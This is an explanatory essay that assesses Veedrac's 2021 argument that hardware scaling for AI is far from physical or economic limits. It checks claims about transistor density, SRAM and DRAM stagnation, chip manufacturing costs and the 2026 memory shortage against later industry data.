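# Veedrac's "Moore's Law, AI, and the Pace of Progress": how much room is left for computing hardware to scale

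## What does the post claim, and whom does it answer?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval. The chip industry has kept up some version of that pace since the 1960s, and AI has depended heavily on it because larger models need more calculation. In late 2021, a writer using the pseudonym Veedrac published "Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress" on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI. Many people in and around the industry believed at the time that Moore's law had ended or was ending. Veedrac argued that neither physics nor economics was close to stopping the growth of computing power for AI.

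### Transistors, nodes and memory

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. Groups of transistors form circuits that add, multiply or compare numbers, and a large modern processor has tens of billions of transistors. Most AI runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations at the same time. Veedrac roughly estimates that a GPU needs one or two million transistors for each 32-bit arithmetic operation it completes per clock cycle, so more transistors generally mean more computation.

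Manufacturers print the circuits onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cut it into chips. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, described his law in 1965 while writing about the cost of this process. Putting more components on one chip makes each component cheaper, until defects ruin so many chips that the saving disappears. At the time, components were cheapest at about 50 per chip. Moore estimated from four data points that this number was doubling every year, and he expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years. It later slowed to a pace usually given as every two years.

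Veedrac uses a simpler measure, transistor density, which is the number of transistors per square millimetre on the most advanced manufacturing process of the day. The number of transistors per chip would also depend on how large companies choose to make their chips for commercial reasons. Apple's A14 phone chip covered 88 square millimetres, Nvidia's A100 data-centre GPU covered 826, and a processor that Cerebras makes from a whole wafer covered 46,225.

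The industry calls each generation of manufacturing a process node and gives it a name such as "3nm", which no longer matches any physical size. Half-pitch, which is half the distance between neighbouring parallel lines, is a better guide to how finely a chip is patterned. The "3nm" node had a half-pitch of about 12 nanometres.

Chips also need to store data, which they do mainly in two kinds of memory. SRAM is fast memory made of transistors on the processor chip. A single transistor loses its state when its input goes away, so an SRAM cell, typically made of six transistors, holds a bit by feeding its output back into its input. DRAM stores each bit as charge in a capacitor behind a single transistor. This makes it denser and cheaper than SRAM, but slower, and it usually sits on separate chips. An AI processor keeps the numbers it is working on in SRAM and, in most designs, the bulk of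 the model in DRAM.

Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors were also faster. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974, and engineers named the effect Dennard scaling. A switching transistor uses power in proportion to CV²f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the frequency at which it switches. If every dimension and the voltage shrink by a factor k, C also falls by k and f can rise by k, so power per transistor falls by k². Since k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the chip runs k times faster while producing the same heat per square millimetre.

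Dennard scaling depended on lowering the voltage, but eventually designers could not lower it much further, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when off. With voltage and frequency fixed, shrinking a transistor's dimensions by a factor of k cuts its power only by k, so a full chip gives off k times as much heat per square millimetre. Designers stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors for more processor cores. Extra cores help a GPU, whose work splits easily into parallel pieces, much more than a conventional processor that executes one instruction after another. Veedrac took the end of Dennard scaling as a warning that an exponential trend based on physical shrinkage can end abruptly.

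### The case for a wall in 2021

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, had made the supply of computing power look decisive for progress in AI. The essayist Gwern, in *scaling hypothesis revisited*, recalled that people first scoffed at the model as a waste, because it was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 but made only moderate gains on benchmarks. Half a year later its output had won people over, and researchers were hurrying to say they had expected it. Gwern's "scaling hypothesis" held that neural networks keep gaining abilities as they grow and train on more data with more computation. If so, anything that stopped hardware from improving might stop AI too.

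One source of growth was also running out. Laboratories had made quick gains by moving from one or a few machines to whole data centres, but they could make that move only once. Veedrac wrote that every later advance in computing power would need new hardware, either better chips or bigger and more expensive data centres.

The best-known pessimist about chips was Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia. "Moore's Law has finished," he told reporters at the CES electronics show in 2019. Huang said that the law used to deliver a tenfold gain every five years and a hundredfold gain every ten, but now delivered a few percent a year, perhaps a doubling in a decade. Doubling every two years gives only a 32-fold gain in ten years, so Huang seems to have had computer performance in mind as well as transistor density. He still held this view in October 2026, when he told a conference in Berlin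 that Moore's law had basically reached its end, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's report *英伟达黄仁勋：人工智能正在推动人类历史上规模最为庞大的基础设施建设* (2026).

A more technical warning came from the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), the chip industry's shared forecast of future manufacturing. The edition that Veedrac quoted projected that half-pitch would reach 12 nanometres in 2022 and then fall by 2 nanometres per node to 8 in 2028, a date that the IRDS has since delayed by five years. After that, logic dimensions would stop shrinking because transistors would have reached the smallest size at which they were still useful, not because the printing tools would have reached their limit. Further gains in density would have to come from 3D stacking, which puts layers of circuits on top of one another. This would add many manufacturing steps, making cost and the share of working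 chips high priorities.

Chip factories, or fabs, also cost more with each new node. A new one could cost as much as $20 billion. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the world's most advanced chips, planned to spend $100 billion on capacity over three years.

Veedrac wrote that together these facts naturally suggest that transistors have stalled and will soon hit a wall, that building ever larger systems out of them is uneconomical, and that scaling therefore cannot drive AI progress much further, "certainly not soon, and possibly not ever". The essay rejects this conclusion, which combines claims from respectable sources, though neither Huang nor the IRDS had drawn it. Huang complained about the rate of improvement, and in Berlin he concluded from it that engineers must improve chips, whole systems, software and algorithms together. The IRDS forecast that density would keep increasing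 after 2028 by another route.

### Four claims

Veedrac's reply has four parts, stated most clearly in Veedrac's own retrospective, *The pace of progress, 4 years later*. The retrospective dates from around late 2025 or early 2026, since it looks back over four years to late 2021 and describes TSMC's "2nm" process as in volume production with no chips yet released.

Veedrac first claims that transistor density had kept growing, much more strongly than Veedrac had expected before looking at the data. Chips' performance on AI work should rise with density, and related measures, such as the speed of links between chips, were mostly keeping pace. The one large exception was DRAM, which was expensive and had stopped improving at its old rate.

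On physics, Veedrac held that the limits people cite often greatly understate how small devices could get and how tightly they could be packed. The roadmap that seemed to show scaling ending still included years of growth, stacking could add orders of magnitude more, and DRAM had many possible successors. Veedrac modeled this argument on Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", in which Feynman asked what the laws of physics permit rather than what factories could do at the time. Feynman's example was DNA, which stores a bit of information in about 50 atoms. Veedrac used the figure to show how far chips are from the physical limit, not to predict that they would reach it.

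The third claim is economic. Even if transistors stop shrinking, new methods might make chips much cheaper to manufacture. If they don't, companies, governments and very rich people have the money and the motive to buy more chips at the existing price.

Last, Veedrac argued that physics sets no effective limit on the size of an AI system. Brains produce general intelligence even though their signals travel very slowly, and Veedrac estimated that a computer would have to be about the size of the moon before delays between its parts put it at a disadvantage to a brain.

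Because these claims work as fallbacks for one another, a sceptic has to refute all of them to defend the pessimistic conclusion. That makes the general thesis hard to refute, but the claims have different consequences. Denser or cheaper transistors lower the price of each calculation, so a fixed budget buys more every year. A bigger budget buys more calculations at the same price, but budgets cannot grow faster than the economy forever. Even someone who fully accepts the fourth claim can't infer from it how fast any of this will happen, and Veedrac also declined to put a timeline on the third.

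Veedrac barely discussed energy in the body of the essay. A note added later concedes that the essay should have covered energy efficiency and photonic computing, which calculates with light.

### What exactly was Veedrac predicting?

Veedrac hedged the main thesis by saying that Moore's law will end, and might very well end soon or suddenly. But people had been predicting its end for so long that *MIT Technology Review* was already calling such predictions an industry joke in 2000, and Veedrac thought this history should make readers cautious about the next alarm unless it came with better reasons.

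This irritated the commenter jacob_cannell, who became the essay's most persistent critic. The first comment began, "I want to bet against you," but jacob_cannell could not tell what the bet would be, and asked how Veedrac disagreed with Huang or the IRDS if Moore's Law might end soon. The commenter wanted a probability distribution over something measurable, either operations per dollar or operations per joule (the number of calculations a chip does for each unit of energy), and offered a forecast of operations per joule as an example.

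Veedrac replied that the uncertainty was legitimate. Veedrac thought progress would probably match the IRDS until 2028, but cautioned that predictions had been wrong before and that the long run of Moore's Law did not prove it could not break. Veedrac gave no probability distribution, but did list seven stances, which are much easier to hold Veedrac to than the essay is.

| Veedrac's stance | Can evidence test it? |
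|---|---|
| 1. Reports of the death of Moore's law are greatly exaggerated, as regards current and past trends | Yes, with figures for transistor density |
| 2. Business as usual until at least about 2028, when the IRDS expects 3D stacking to take over | Yes, and it has a date |
| 3. AI performance grows roughly in proportion to transistor density times clock frequency, major changes of chip architecture aside | In part, because the exception is wide |
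| 4. Some memory technology with much better scaling displaces traditional DRAM, likely this decade | Yes, and it has a rough date |
| 5. Other forms of scaling, such as 3D integration, continually make progress, at no stated rate | Barely: only a halt would count against it |
| 6. Systems grow in proportion to the money spent, and resources run out before physics does | Only if somebody reaches a physical limit first |
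| 7. Systems much larger and more capable than those of 2021 are feasible | No, it says what physics allows |

The complaint about hedging is fair to the essay but only partly fair to the list. The second and fourth stances include dates and could turn out to be clearly wrong. The third would be a strong prediction without its exception, but the exception excludes changes like the one-time move to specialised designs, which Veedrac says in the essay was largely responsible for recent gains in AI hardware.

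jacob_cannell's point about the second stance still holds despite the list, though. Veedrac expected the years to 2028 to roughly follow the IRDS roadmap, so there was no disagreement with the IRDS to bet on over that period. Veedrac disputed the inference from the roadmap to a ceiling on AI, and jacob_cannell did not defend that inference. The reply to the sixth stance granted that one can always spend more on computing, and that there was probably room to increase that spending by orders of magnitude. Their argument then moved to energy, where they did disagree.

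The later stances are hard to grade for a different reason. A chip with a hundred layers of logic may be physically possible even if nobody ever builds one, so a few years can do little to confirm or refute the claim. In *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, Veedrac reviewed the original argument point by point and wrote "Still too speculative to judge" next to the point about stacking.

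## Are transistors still getting denser and cheaper, and how far could they shrink?

Veedrac's case for further growth starts with a graph showing that transistor density doubled every 2.5 years for 50 years, with very little deviation. Chipmakers kept up this pace through repeated redesigns of the transistor, steeply rising factory costs, and a delay of many years in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns using light of very short wavelength. Veedrac argued that a trend that has held up this well should be the default forecast.

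The essay's figures for the trend don't agree with each other. Veedrac wrote that density had improved more than 30-million-fold over the 50 years, which takes almost 25 doublings, or one every 2.0 years. A doubling every 2.5 years gives only about a million-fold improvement (2²⁰). The slower rate fits real chips better. Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had about 2,300 transistors on 12 mm², or 190 per mm², and Apple's M1 laptop chip of 2020 has about 134 million per mm². That is a 700,000-fold rise in 49 years, or one doubling every 2.5 years. The 30-million figure is closer to the growth in transistors per chip, which was faster because chips also got bigger.

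The argument also rested on past false alarms. In 2000, an *MIT Technology Review* article called predictions of the end of Moore's Law an industry joke, but said the current alarm might be different. The finest chips then had pitches of 180 nanometres, and the industry's roadmap required 100 by 2005, with "no known solutions" to some of the problems in between. Veedrac estimated that density had since risen about 300-fold, again doubling about every 2.5 years. The alarm was partly right, though, because Dennard scaling ended a few years later and clock speeds stalled. Density kept rising on schedule, but without one of its main benefits.

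Veedrac had no long series of performance data for AI workloads, so the essay used video games to estimate how much performance extra transistors bring. According to the essay, Nvidia's RTX 3090 graphics card of 2020 had 9.4 times the transistors of the GTX 590 of 2011 and ran games 5.4 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, speed grew three quarters as much as transistor count (log 5.4 ÷ log 9.4 ≈ 0.75). At that rate, doubling the transistors would make a card about 1.7 times as fast. Veedrac expected AI to benefit at least as much, because its calculations are more regular than a game's.

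However, this comparison counts only one of the GTX 590's two chips. Each chip had 3 billion transistors, so the newer card's 28 billion is 4.7 times the older card's total, not 9.4 times. The newer card was 5.4 times as fast, partly because of higher clock speeds. The corrected numbers support Veedrac's point better than the original ones, though they still cover only two cards.

### Density since 2020

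When Veedrac returned to the question in *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, the densest chips on sale had only about 35% more transistors per mm² than Apple's M1, which had about 134 million per mm². SemiAnalysis' *Apple's A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²* gives the same density for Apple's A14 phone chip, which uses the same TSMC 5nm process and fits 11.8 billion transistors into 88 mm².

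The trend implies a fourfold rise in density in the five years after the M1. A 35% rise over that period amounts to one doubling every eleven or twelve years, close to the one per decade that Huang complained about in 2019. Veedrac pointed out that the M1 was above the trend line and that density has often fallen below the line shortly before a major new process. Both points are fair, but they explain only part of the gap. Even if the M1 had been a full doubling ahead of the trend, density should still have doubled by late 2025.

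The major new process, TSMC's "2nm" N2, reached Apple's phones in September 2026 with the A20 Pro. *Apple A20 Pro* (Schilling, 2026) reported that the chip is the same size as its predecessor, but *Apple A20 Pro Tech Specs* (Sokolovsky, 2026) leaves the transistor count blank, so we can't calculate the chip's density from those specifications.

Analysts have instead estimated how tightly each process can pack standard logic circuits. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, estimates about 313 million transistors per mm² for N2, 238 million for Intel's 18A and 231 million for Samsung's competing process, according to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*. TrendForce (2025) reported much lower rival estimates of 236 million for N2 and 184 million for 18A. These estimates depend heavily on which mix of circuits the analyst assumes.

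Whole chips never reach these densities. SemiAnalysis calculated that the A14 achieved 78% of the theoretical maximum for TSMC's 5nm process, while earlier Apple chips had achieved over 90% of theirs. That implies a maximum of about 172 million transistors per mm² for 5nm. N2 improves on this by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8, depending on which estimate is right. The trend would have given a factor of 5.3 over the six years between the two generations of iPhone chips.

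AI processors have done better. Nvidia's 2020 A100 had 54 billion transistors on 826 mm², or 66 million per mm². Its 2026 successor, Rubin, has 336 billion on two dies (separate pieces of silicon) of around 800 mm² each, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. That is about 210 million per mm², a little over three times the A100's density. Neither chip used the newest process of its day, so the comparison is fairly even.

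| Comparison | Actual growth | Growth at a doubling every 2.5 years | Actual doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Densest chip on sale, 2020 to late 2025 | 1.35× | 4× | 11–12 years |
| Logic density of TSMC's process, 5nm to 2nm, 2020 to 2026 | 1.4–1.8× | 5.3× | 7–13 years |
| Density of Nvidia's data-centre GPU, 2020 to 2026 | about 3.2× | 5.3× | about 3.6 years |
| Transistors in Nvidia's data-centre GPU, 2020 to 2026 | 6.2× | 5.3× | about 2.3 years |

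The last row shows how Nvidia kept up the old pace, by roughly tripling the density and doubling the amount of silicon. AMD has gone further in this direction with its MI455X, which has 320 billion transistors, 72% more than the previous generation, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive*. AMD makes the compute dies on N2 and stacks them on larger base dies. The die sizes estimated in Chips and Cheese's *CES 2026* add up to over 3,000 mm² of silicon in the package, which means an average of only about 100 million transistors per mm². We can't infer the density of the N2 dies from this average because it includes dies with very different jobs.

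Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive of Intel, insisted that Moore's law was alive but conceded that doubling had slowed to about every three years, according to Sims in *Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger says Moore's Law isn't dead*. Progress since 2020 looks slower than that for the leading process, but only slightly slower for Nvidia's GPUs.

### Why did progress slow?

Much of the problem was SRAM, the fast memory on the processor chip. TSMC's main 3nm process, N3E, packed logic more tightly than 5nm, but its SRAM cells were the same size. Suppose logic and SRAM each fill half of a chip, and a new process packs logic 1.6 times as densely but doesn't shrink the SRAM. The logic then takes up 31% of the original area instead of 50%, the SRAM still takes up 50%, and the chip becomes only 1.23 times as dense. Even if the logic shrank to nothing, the density would only double. AI processors depend on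 SRAM, so their designers can't simply leave it out.

SRAM has since become somewhat denser. LaPedus (2025), in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, reported that Intel and TSMC separately presented SRAM designs for their new processes at a conference in February 2025. Both companies claim about 38 megabits per mm², which Veedrac calculated to be a gain of just under 20%. The cells may have shrunk by less. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, an analysis of N2 for TechInsights, explains that published densities cover a whole memory array, including the circuits that serve the cells. At 7nm, the cells filled only 67.5% of the array, and this share changes from one process to the next. TSMC could therefore raise the array's density by shrinking the other circuits, and its first N2 paper gave no cell size.

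Veedrac judged that the evidence "certainly favours Moore hitting issues" and admitted to having missed how important SRAM would become. That oversight is the biggest error in the original essay's account of density. Veedrac had assumed that SRAM would shrink along with the transistors it is made from, and had looked for problems in DRAM instead.

The IRDS has also revised its roadmap and now expects a half-pitch of 8 nanometres in 2033 instead of 2028, with 7 nanometres a year later. It attributes the delay partly to other improvements that have made finer lines less urgent. Engineers now design circuits and manufacturing processes together so that each circuit takes up less space, and they put more dies into one package. They can also move the power supply wires to the back of the chip, which frees space on the front without shrinking anything.

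Veedrac left open whether this means that scaling has plateaued or that the industry keeps finding easier gains first. EUV is a precedent for the second reading, because chipmakers put it off for years by getting more out of their existing machines. But density didn't stay on trend, so the easier gains haven't fully replaced finer lines. Back-side power may yet contribute more. Intel's 18A is one of the first processes to use it, and Jones expected TSMC to follow in 2026 or 2027. But so far, both sets of estimates put 18A's density well below that of N2, which keeps its power wires on the front.

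The delay matters for the second of Veedrac's seven stances, that business as usual would continue until about 2028. Veedrac took the old roadmap to imply around 10⁹ transistors per mm² by that year, about 20 times the density of Nvidia's GPUs in 2021. Rubin is about four times as dense as those GPUs. Density would have to rise another fivefold within two years, and N2 can't provide that even on the most generous estimate.

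### How much room does physics leave?

A slowdown doesn't prove that transistors are near their smallest possible size. Veedrac tested whether they are by estimating how many atoms each transistor would use at the 2028 density.

At 10⁹ transistors per mm², each one occupies a square of silicon about 32 nanometres on a side, or roughly 120 by 120 atoms. Veedrac imagined a 30 by 30 by 4 millimetre block containing 100 layers of logic, each 40 micrometres thick. At that density, the block would hold 900 × 10⁹ × 100 transistors, or about 10¹⁴. That is roughly 35 times as many as the 2.6 trillion on Cerebras's wafer-sized processor of 2021 (Veedrac says 50 times). The block would contain about 2×10²³ silicon atoms, or about 2×10⁹ per transistor.

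Nearly all of those atoms are there because the layers are thick. Each transistor sits on a column of silicon more than a thousand times taller than it is wide. A transistor that fit into a cube 120 atoms on a side would need about 1.7 million atoms. Veedrac multiplied this by ten to allow for wiring and power, which gives about 2×10⁷ atoms per transistor, a hundred times fewer than in the stacked block. Even this design would use far more atoms per bit than DNA.

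The arithmetic holds up, and it shows that the number of atoms wouldn't prevent a device from having vastly more transistors than today's chips. It doesn't show how to build such a device or when one could be built. Veedrac wrote that it was unclear which technologies would realise the compact version, or whether it was practically reachable. The comparison with DNA is also weaker than it looks, because DNA stores information but doesn't switch billions of times a second.

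Veedrac supported the figure of a hundred layers by citing flash memory, which Intel was already selling with 144. But flash makers save money by depositing many layers and then etching holes through all of them at once. Each logic layer has a different, more complicated pattern and needs its own series of expensive steps. Veedrac hoped that the regularity of AI calculations would allow similar shortcuts. The MI455X, which stacks compute dies on base dies, has two layers of logic circuits, and heat makes each extra layer harder to add (see the next section).

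Laboratory work since 2021 has supported Veedrac's view that people understate what physics allows. A transistor's gate controls whether current flows through its channel. Engineers had thought silicon gates shorter than about 10 nanometres impractical because electrons would leak through by quantum tunnelling and the transistor would never properly turn off. Koch and Patel (2025), in *TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory*, describe an Intel transistor with a 6-nanometre gate that switches almost as sharply as theory permits at room temperature. One measure of leakage was still about twice as bad as in TSMC's N2 process, but they expect Intel can reduce it enough for mass production.

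A shorter gate doesn't by itself make a chip denser, because the contacts and wires around it take up space too. The next large gain will probably come from stacking the two complementary types of transistor used in logic circuits instead of placing them side by side. Koch and Patel estimate that this would multiply density by about 1.5. TSMC has built a working logic gate this way, but manufacturers still have to learn to make the upper transistor in volume without ruining the lower one. A gain of that size over the highest density estimate for N2 would give about 470 million transistors per mm², still less than half of what Veedrac expected for 2028.

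In many roadmaps for the 2030s, a sheet of material a few atoms thick then replaces the silicon channel. These materials are much further from production. Koch and Patel write that laboratories can barely make one good transistor with a reasonably short channel, while a factory would need billions on every wafer. They think Intel's result will delay the switch, since no chipmaker will take on such a difficult material while silicon still works.

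### Are transistors still getting cheaper?

Moore's original argument was about cost, and density lowers cost only if the price of a wafer rises more slowly than the number of working transistors on it, as was the case for decades. Hutcheson (2025), a TechInsights analyst who championed Moore's law for over 40 years, argues in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* that manufacturing has become so complex that the cost of each unit of wafer area is now rising faster than density. Hutcheson thinks chipmakers can still use smaller transistors to make more valuable products, but no longer to make cheaper ones.

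How well the numbers support this depends on the price of N2 wafers, which TSMC doesn't publish. Reports in 2025 put it at $30,000 per wafer. Jones had estimated that 3nm wafers sold for thousands of dollars less than $20,000, so the price would have risen by over 50%. TSMC says only that density rose by more than 15%, so each transistor would cost at least 30% more. Jones doubted the reported price, partly because it would drive customers to Intel and Samsung. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) covered a later report that put the increase over 3nm at only 10–20%, which would leave the cost of a transistor almost unchanged.

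Comparing N2 with TSMC's older 5nm family gives a similar result. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* puts a 5nm-family wafer at around $15,000. If an N2 wafer costs between $22,000 and $30,000 and holds 1.4 to 1.8 times as many transistors, each transistor costs between about 20% less and just over 40% more than on 5nm. If density had stayed on trend and wafer prices had stayed flat, it would cost about 80% less. Together, the estimates suggest that transistors have roughly stopped getting cheaper, but they are too uncertain to confirm Hutcheson's claim of an actual increase.

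Prices are still rising. In July 2026, *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reported that TSMC planned to raise its basic prices for advanced processes by 5–10% in 2027, with a further 10–15% on extra orders of high-performance chips. By November, chip designers expected wafer prices at TSMC and other manufacturers to rise by 10% to more than 20%, according to *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (TechSpot, 2026). Part of the increase reflects scarcity, because AI companies want more wafers than the factories can make. That part could reverse if demand fell or new factories opened, but the complexity that Hutcheson describes would remain.

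### Could chipmakers print chips more cheaply?

Veedrac anticipated that shrinking transistors might stop saving money, and suggested that a different manufacturing method could take over. The main candidate was nanoimprint lithography, which forms the circuit pattern by pressing a stamp into a soft material on the wafer. Patterning the finest layers today takes an EUV machine the size of a bus, which Veedrac priced at over $100 million. It makes its light by firing lasers at droplets of tin, and its mirrors are smooth to within less than an atom's width. A stamp can produce lines about as fine with much simpler equipment, and Veedrac asked readers to imagine chips that cost as little per unit area as television screens, which are also covered in circuitry.

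Nanoimprint has progressed since then, but mostly in research. Canon (2024) shipped a machine to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a consortium of chip companies, public bodies and research institutions, which will use it for research and prototypes. The stamps have also improved. Dai Nippon Printing (2025) announced one with lines 10 nanometres wide, which it considers fine enough for the "1.4nm" generation of logic chips. According to TrendForce's *Japan Develops 10nm Nanoimprint Technology, with Potential to Tackle EUV Bottleneck* (2025), customers have begun evaluating the stamp, and the company aims to mass-produce it in 2027.

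The main difficulties with nanoimprint are alignment and defects, rather than printing fine lines. A chip has dozens of patterned layers, and each must line up with the one below to within a few nanometres, which is hard to do with a physical stamp. The stamp also touches the wafer, so a speck of dirt can damage the stamp and spoil every chip it prints afterwards. Bits&Chips' *Nanoimprint lithography won't compete with EUV anytime soon* concludes that the technique suits optical parts, sensors and less advanced chips, where alignment and defects matter less, and that EUV will remain in use for the most advanced ones. The IRDS is more encouraging, reporting that nanoimprint is improving rapidly on defects, speed and alignment.

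Even if nanoimprint stamping worked perfectly, it would replace only the patterning step. Veedrac says processors cost much more per square millimetre than televisions because making them involves slow steps such as depositing material one atomic layer at a time and etching complex shapes into it. A factory using nanoimprint would still have to do both.

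## Could memory or energy stop progress before transistor size does?

Cheaper processors would help much less if the memory beside them stayed expensive. Veedrac thought DRAM, which holds the bulk of most AI models, was more likely than transistor density to limit scaling in the short term. DRAM had improved exponentially until around 2010 and then stagnated. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* shows the same slowdown. The price of a gigabyte fell tenfold about every five years between 1957 and 2020, but at the pace since 2010 a tenfold fall would take 14 to 19 years. Growth in DRAM density slowed even more. At its fastest, density doubled every 18 months, which is a hundredfold gain in a decade, but Patel, Koch and Tanj's *The Memory Wall* (2024) puts the gain over the most recent decade at only twofold.

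### Why did DRAM stop shrinking quickly?

A DRAM cell stores its bit as about 40,000 electrons in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip rewrites every cell about 30 times a second. To read the bit, the chip turns on the cell's transistor and lets the charge spread onto a long wire shared by many cells. The wire has about five times the cell's capacitance, so the signal is very weak, and an amplifier has to detect it by comparing the wire's voltage with that of an idle neighbouring wire. A cell that held much less charge would be unreadable.

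The charge a capacitor holds at a given voltage depends on the area of its two surfaces and the gap between them. The gap can't get much thinner before the insulator breaks down, so the area has to stay roughly constant while the cell shrinks. Manufacturers have managed this by making capacitors taller. If each capacitor is a cylinder that stores charge on its wall, halving the diameter fits four times as many cells into the same chip area. Each cylinder must then be twice as tall to keep its wall area, which makes its height-to-width ratio four times as large. Capacitors are now about 1,000 nanometres tall and a few tens of nanometres wide, and the ratio is approaching 100 to 1. Veedrac argued that no trend can last long if it needs a physical dimension to grow exponentially.

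One commenter on the essay explained in more detail why memory cells are hard to shrink. Thinner wires have more resistance, which cancels out other improvements and keeps the charge each cell needs about the same. The materials also set a minimum diameter for the capacitor, and the industry found the best materials long ago. Manufacturers can still pack capacitors closer together by making the holes they are built in straighter, with less difference between the widest and narrowest parts, but progress is slow and will end once the holes are perfectly straight. The commenter estimated that a core of Amazon's Graviton2 server processor cost about $5, while the 4 gigabytes of memory assigned to it cost about $12.

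Veedrac similarly estimated that AMD's RX 6800 XT graphics card, which sold for $649, contained about $210 worth of DRAM at retail prices. Even so, the amount of memory on GPUs had grown about tenfold in ten years, as fast as transistor density.

### Would another memory replace DRAM?

Veedrac predicted that another memory would displace DRAM by about 2030 because there were many candidates, the need was great, and computers had changed memory technologies several times before. The essay's main example was NRAM, which the company Nantero was developing. Each NRAM cell contains a jumble of carbon nanotubes that a voltage can push together, closing a switch, or pull apart, opening it. The tubes stay in place when the power goes off, and the cell needs no capacitor.

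Nantero claimed it could reach 640 megabits per mm² in each layer, about twice the density of Micron's best DRAM at the time. It also described stacks of up to 16 chips with eight layers of cells each, which would hold about 10 gigabytes per mm² in total. Veedrac calculated that a single eight-layer chip covering Cerebras's wafer-sized processor would provide 240 terabytes. This mistakes bits for bytes, since 8 × 640 megabits × 46,225 mm² is about 240 terabits, or 30 terabytes. The corrected amount is still over 700 times the 40 gigabytes of SRAM on the Cerebras wafer.

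The forecast has held up less well. In *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, Veedrac reported that the alternative memory technologies of 2021 had "all gone quiet", particularly after 3D XPoint, one of the more advanced candidates, was discontinued. DRAM had meanwhile kept doubling about once a decade, which was more than Veedrac had expected.

Alternatives to DRAM struggled more with cost, durability, speed and manufacturing yield than with density. Patel and colleagues describe a magnetic memory from SK Hynix and Kioxia that was slightly denser than Micron's DRAM, and a ferroelectric memory from Micron that was roughly as dense but too expensive to make. Other candidates wore out too quickly, were too slow, or produced too many faulty chips. The magnetic memories on sale held megabytes instead of gigabytes.

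Veedrac concluded that "the most boringly normal possible solution" is usually the most likely one, and that having ten candidates had helped less than expected. The candidates' chances were far from independent, because all ten had to beat the same product, which factories had spent decades making cheaper. Assuming independence would make success look too likely, since ten technologies with a 10% chance each would produce at least one success 65% of the time.

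The usual solution for AI has been HBM, which stacks 8 or 12 DRAM chips and connects them with more than a thousand vertical wires. HBM moves data much faster than ordinary DRAM, but the wiring takes up so much space that each chip is about twice as large as an ordinary one with the same capacity. In 2024, Patel and colleagues estimated that HBM cost at least three times as much per gigabyte as standard memory. It made up about half the manufacturing cost of Nvidia's H100 GPU, and over 60% for the next generation, Blackwell.

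Two changes to DRAM itself could make it denser. The first stands the transistor upright beneath the capacitor, which shrinks the cell by a third, so 50% more cells could in principle fit into the same area. Samsung aims to mass-produce this design around 2028, and its Chinese competitor CXMT plans samples by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung and CXMT Advance 4F² DRAM as Micron Develops 3D Options* (2026).

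The second is 3D DRAM, which builds many layers of cells within one chip, as flash memory does. Veedrac mentioned stacking DRAM in 2021 but gave it much less attention than NRAM. SK hynix plans to start mass production by 2031, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2031-ben indulhat az SK hynix 3D DRAM gyártása* (2026). The company needs about 75 layers to match its densest current DRAM, so its first product, with 100 layers, would be only a third denser. Larger gains would come from 200 or 300 layers, which require new manufacturing methods. Even if 3D DRAM counts as a replacement for traditional DRAM, this schedule misses Veedrac's date.

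### The memory shortage of 2026

Slow progress in density has also made DRAM supply less flexible. SemiAnalysis pointed out in *Moore’s Law is Dead for DRAM and that is Great for SemiCap* (2020) that once cells stop shrinking, manufacturers can increase output only by processing more wafers, and most of the increase requires new factories. These take years to build, so a sudden rise in demand mainly raises prices.

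AI caused such a rise in 2026. In the third quarter, DRAM makers earned 369% more than a year earlier while shipping about 4% more bits, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. A standard 2-gigabyte chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. That is $24 per gigabyte, compared with around $3 in 2024. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash memory would take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027.

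HBM is even more expensive. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a forecast of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for the latest generation in 2027. At those prices, every 100 gigabytes beside a processor would cost $2,400 to $4,400.

The DRAM shortage doesn't look close to ending. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported that industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to fall by 30% to 50% over the following two to three quarters. TechRadar reported that suppliers expect shortages into 2028 and beyond. DRAM prices have always moved in cycles, and new factories could bring them down again, so capacitors can't explain the whole increase. But Veedrac was right that DRAM was the weak point. AI hardware has kept growing because buyers have paid the higher prices, though each dollar now buys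 less memory than it did two years ago.

### Does power already limit GPUs?

The commenter jacob_cannell claimed that power was already the main constraint on GPU designers. A chip turns all the power it uses into heat, and a reasonably priced cooler can only remove so much of it. If transistor density doubles but each transistor uses as much energy as before, only half of them can run at once within the same limit. The rest, called dark silicon, must stay idle to keep the chip from overheating. jacob_cannell saw evidence of this in Nvidia's chips, which increasingly had separate units for different kinds of work. Nvidia's RTX 3090 had attracted attention for drawing 350 watts, and the commenter thought a 3-kilowatt consumer card would be unsellable.

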